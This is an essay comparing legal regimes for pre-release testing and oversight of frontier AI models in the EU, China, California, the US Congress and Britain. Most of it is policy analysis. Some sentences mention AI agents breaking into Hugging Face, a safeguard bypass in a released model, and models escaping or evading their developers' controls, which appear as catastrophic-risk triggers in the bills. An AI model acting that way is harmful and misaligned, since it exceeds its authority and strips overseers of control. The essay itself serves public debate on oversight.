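If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In an emergency it can act before opening formal proceedings, and the July regulation expressly allows it to keep a model off the market. To do so, it needs both an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming test result alone is therefore not enough, though a developer that went ahead with the release without addressing the danger would probably be breaking the Act.

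### After release, for the most part

The power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to an annotated online copy of *Article 92*. Developers' duties had begun a year earlier. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, and the Commission's edition of the law, updated to 27 July, shows no change to Article 92. The detailed regulation on access followed on 10 August.

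The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 in the first four months. This is only weak evidence of reluctance, because requesting documents is the usual first step under the law, and a developer facing a fine might well grant access informally. But without an announced evaluation, nobody outside the Commission knows whether the AI Office has the staff and secure computers to use the access it can demand.

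The Act does not require developers to submit each new model and wait for a response before releasing it. Its duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The AI Office can therefore examine a released model far more deeply than AISI can, but AISI sees more models before release. The emergency power suggests that the Commission expects to intervene before some launches, presumably after a worrying report from the developer.

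Another gap in the EU rules is that they cover only models on the European market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so the AI Office would have struggled to argue that the model was on sale in Europe. It would be even harder to apply the rules to a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal research.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, moves some of the checking earlier. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

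Before releasing such a model, a signatory has to complete a risk assessment and write a report describing the model, its test results and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report first. Officials may therefore not see the full evidence until launch day, and the Code does not require the company to wait for their approval.

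Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, unless it is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model that has already been through the process. They are also exempt if they searched early enough and could not find a suitable evaluator. This second exemption is understandable while so few organisations can do the work, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard. The evaluators do not have to be government testers, although AISI's work could presumably count.

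Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta still has to obey the Act and can expect more requests for information, since the AI Office has no Code report from it to rely on. Under the American and British systems, by contrast, a company that declines to sign an agreement can carry on as before.

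### China and California

China has required assessment before public release since August 2023. The rule covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company tests its service against an official standard, then files the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with information about its training data and its lists of blocked words. Officials also try the service through a test account. If they are not satisfied, the company cannot launch it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

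The Chinese standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. The model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It also has to answer at least 95% of a set of permissible ones, so that a developer can't pass by blocking everything. A model could pass and still be very capable of hacking. No Western institute has such clear pass marks, but they are much easier to set for forbidden answers than for the ability to break into a network.

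California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only documents. The largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The state has no right to run the model, so it relies on the developer's account of the test results. New York has a similar law, and Illinois passed a frontier-model bill shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

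### The bills in Washington

Congress has several bills to choose from. They differ most in who would examine a model and who could stop it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the most demanding bill in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls this pre-market approval. The term is a little strong for the bill as introduced, because developers would have to take part in the programme before deploying a model but would not have to reach a particular score. Those who deployed without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department has the weapons laboratories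 and runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, so it could test things that CAISI can't.

A framework proposed in June 2026 would instead make evaluation by CAISI compulsory before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), comments on the proposal by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

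Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five new models in September 2026, counting Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one. At CAISI's earlier pace of about two evaluations a month, more than half of them would have been released without an evaluation, even if every developer had followed the rule.

The bill with the broadest support is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a discussion draft. It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

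FRONTIER would assign examinations to private firms licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each "very large" developer would have to retain one of these independent verification organisations, which could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. The organisations would assess developers continuously, but no test would be required before each launch. A developer is very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would therefore be exempt, however capable its model was.

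The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the government license evaluators, but developers would choose them and presumably pay them. The bill addresses this conflict of interest in an unusual way. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Evaluators would therefore have a reason to document the problems they find.

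If an evaluator concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model's release, development or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

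The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information that is already available from a source other than an AI model. Showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, which was Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June, would therefore not be enough to qualify for the exclusion.

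In other respects, the bill would have protected Anthropic. Its emergency orders would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would have needed a written finding, or at least a preliminary determination, that the bypass could lead to catastrophic damage, and it would have had trouble supporting either with the published evidence. Officials might still have used export controls for a different stated reason, such as espionage.

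Another House bill followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. This power would apply after a model was found to be risky and would not by itself give anyone access before release.

### Anthropic's draft

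On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like FRONTIER, it would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

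Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in FRONTIER, and the bill covers fewer causes of that harm. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls.

The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

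FRONTIER could keep a model off the market during a dispute, whereas Anthropic's draft would normally leave it available until the government won. Wrongly suspending Fable 5 for 18 days inconvenienced customers and hurt Anthropic. Leaving a model in use for 18 days while it helped someone make a biological weapon could be far worse, and the developer could not undo the harm. Since both proposals apply only to imminent catastrophes, the second mistake should weigh more, so FRONTIER's approach of suspending first is safer. Its expiry dates and hearing limit the damage if officials are wrong.

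Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer a judge, because it lost two products within hours on evidence it had not seen in writing. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought the company was more afraid of having rules enforced against it than worried about enforcing them on everyone. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this combination would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

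Hashim credits the draft with better company security provisions than FRONTIER's, and with ways to handle containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

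### Britain's unwritten bill

British governments have been promising legislation for three years. Donelan told MPs in 2023 that it would follow eventually. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent public body.

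The government did not introduce that bill in 2025. Ministers first delayed it, reportedly to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and then talked about a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Adding copyright made legislating much harder, because it set AI companies against musicians, authors and newspapers over a question unrelated to testing.

By August 2026 Narayan would say only that compulsory tests were not ruled out. The government had better reasons to act that autumn, including 17 days without access, the letter from AISI's directors and pressure from MPs. Burnham's response in November focused on international standards and letting independent experts into the laboratories. No bill requiring developers to share unreleased models appears to have followed by early December.

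Under Kyle's plan, the companies that had made promises would have to let AISI test their models. The government never published the most important practical details, such as which models the duty covered, how long AISI would have to test them, whether developers must remove the safeguards, and what would happen after an alarming result. A law that only made the existing promises binding would leave these questions unanswered.

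| Law or proposal | Who must share | What, and with whom | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Documents and, on request, the model, with the AI Office | Mostly after release | Repairs, restriction or recall |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A report with the AI Office; the model with outside evaluators | Testing before release; report by release or soon after | The company decides, by its own published criteria |
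| Chinese filing rules | Providers of public AI services | Test results, data details and a test account, with the internet regulator | Before public launch | No launch |
| California's SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Documents, with the public and the state | By release, then regularly | No automatic consequence |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Code, data and weights on request, with the Energy Department | Before deployment | No set consequence |
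| FRONTIER Act | Very large developers | Unredacted records, with a licensed private evaluator | Continuously | Referral within 72 hours; possible emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Models and practices, with a self-certified evaluator | Not reported | Commerce Department must win in court |
| British plans | Companies with voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, with AISI | Before release | Undecided |

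### What compulsion would change

A legal duty would stop companies from refusing access. Under such a duty, Meta could not have spent months settling "details" with CAISI while releasing models on schedule. The Congressional Research Service warned of this gap in voluntary access and of two others that a legal duty alone would not fix: the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. A badly drafted law could make those two gaps permanent, since Congress rarely revisits technical thresholds. FRONTIER would let officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it, even though developers keep learning to build more capable models with less computing.

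A smaller country also has to make sure its law reaches the company. A British duty that applied only to models on the British market would have missed Mythos 5.1 for the same reason the EU's did. Parliament could apply the duty to any developer with substantial operations in Britain, which would cover Google DeepMind, based in London, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have British offices. Britain would still need a penalty to threaten them with, and a company forced to choose between the British and US governments would probably side with the US. But the White House's request in September had no legal force, so a British statute would have given Anthropic a good reason to decline it, which the company lacked when both governments were only asking.

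Whether compulsory access would slow releases depends mainly on what happens when the testers run out of time. If the developer has to wait for them, an underfunded agency can delay a harmless product for months. If the developer can proceed, as under the June framework, testing causes little delay but also gives little protection. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed testing period and enough funding for the testers to use it. A period of 20 or 30 days is short compared with the months that developers already spend using a model internally. Even well-funded testing misses things. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update on the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, wants testing before release paired with reports of what goes wrong afterwards, but the bill has no standing system for such reports.

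In the United States, a developer could also challenge the law as a violation of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine this risk for a law requiring government approval before a model's release. The closest precedent they discuss concerns an encryption program from the 1990s whose author, Daniel Bernstein, needed a government licence to publish it. A trial court treated the program as speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, but the case never produced a binding rule. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

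Even if the First Amendment did protect models, they think an approval requirement would probably survive as an "administrative" restraint, a form of licensing that courts allow with proper procedural safeguards. Courts reviewing film censorship in the 1960s required a quick decision, prompt access to a judge and a burden of proof on the censor. FRONTIER's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these requirements. A ban on publishing dangerous AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

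A law that only required access for testing would not restrict speech, so a dispute over trade secrets is more likely. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may have to pay for disclosing them after promising confidentiality. It also held that the government could require a company to submit such data as a condition of selling its product, if the company knew the terms in advance. Clear confidentiality rules would therefore make a testing law easier to defend in court and more acceptable to companies.

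Mark and Scher expect administrative law to cause more trouble than free speech law. Courts want clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance, so an executive order would not be enough. Even with that authority, agencies have to consult the public on detailed rules. FRONTIER allows 180 days for its main regulations, while Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in 153 days in 2026. Rules that named particular tests would be out of date when they took effect. It would be better for the law to set the duty to share, the time allowed and the right of appeal, and to leave the choice of tests to the testers.

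The most serious drawback of compulsion is that it may make developers less candid, which is hard to prevent through legislative drafting. Much of what Anthropic showed government testers in 2025 came out of close, voluntary cooperation, and no statute can require that candour. If a finding may lead to a fine, the developer's engineers will send questions to the lawyers, and the testers may get only what the law specifies. The EU is most exposed to this problem because the Commission both evaluates models and punishes their developers.

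American aviation dealt with a similar problem by separating the collection of safety reports from enforcement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and passes the lessons to the regulator without names. An AI law could similarly require a basic test and let the institute keep anything else it learns out of penalty proceedings. The law would need an exception for imminent danger, because an institute that found a model able to cause mass deaths would have to disclose it. Developers would still withhold some information, but they would have less reason to than if every conversation with a tester could become evidence against them.
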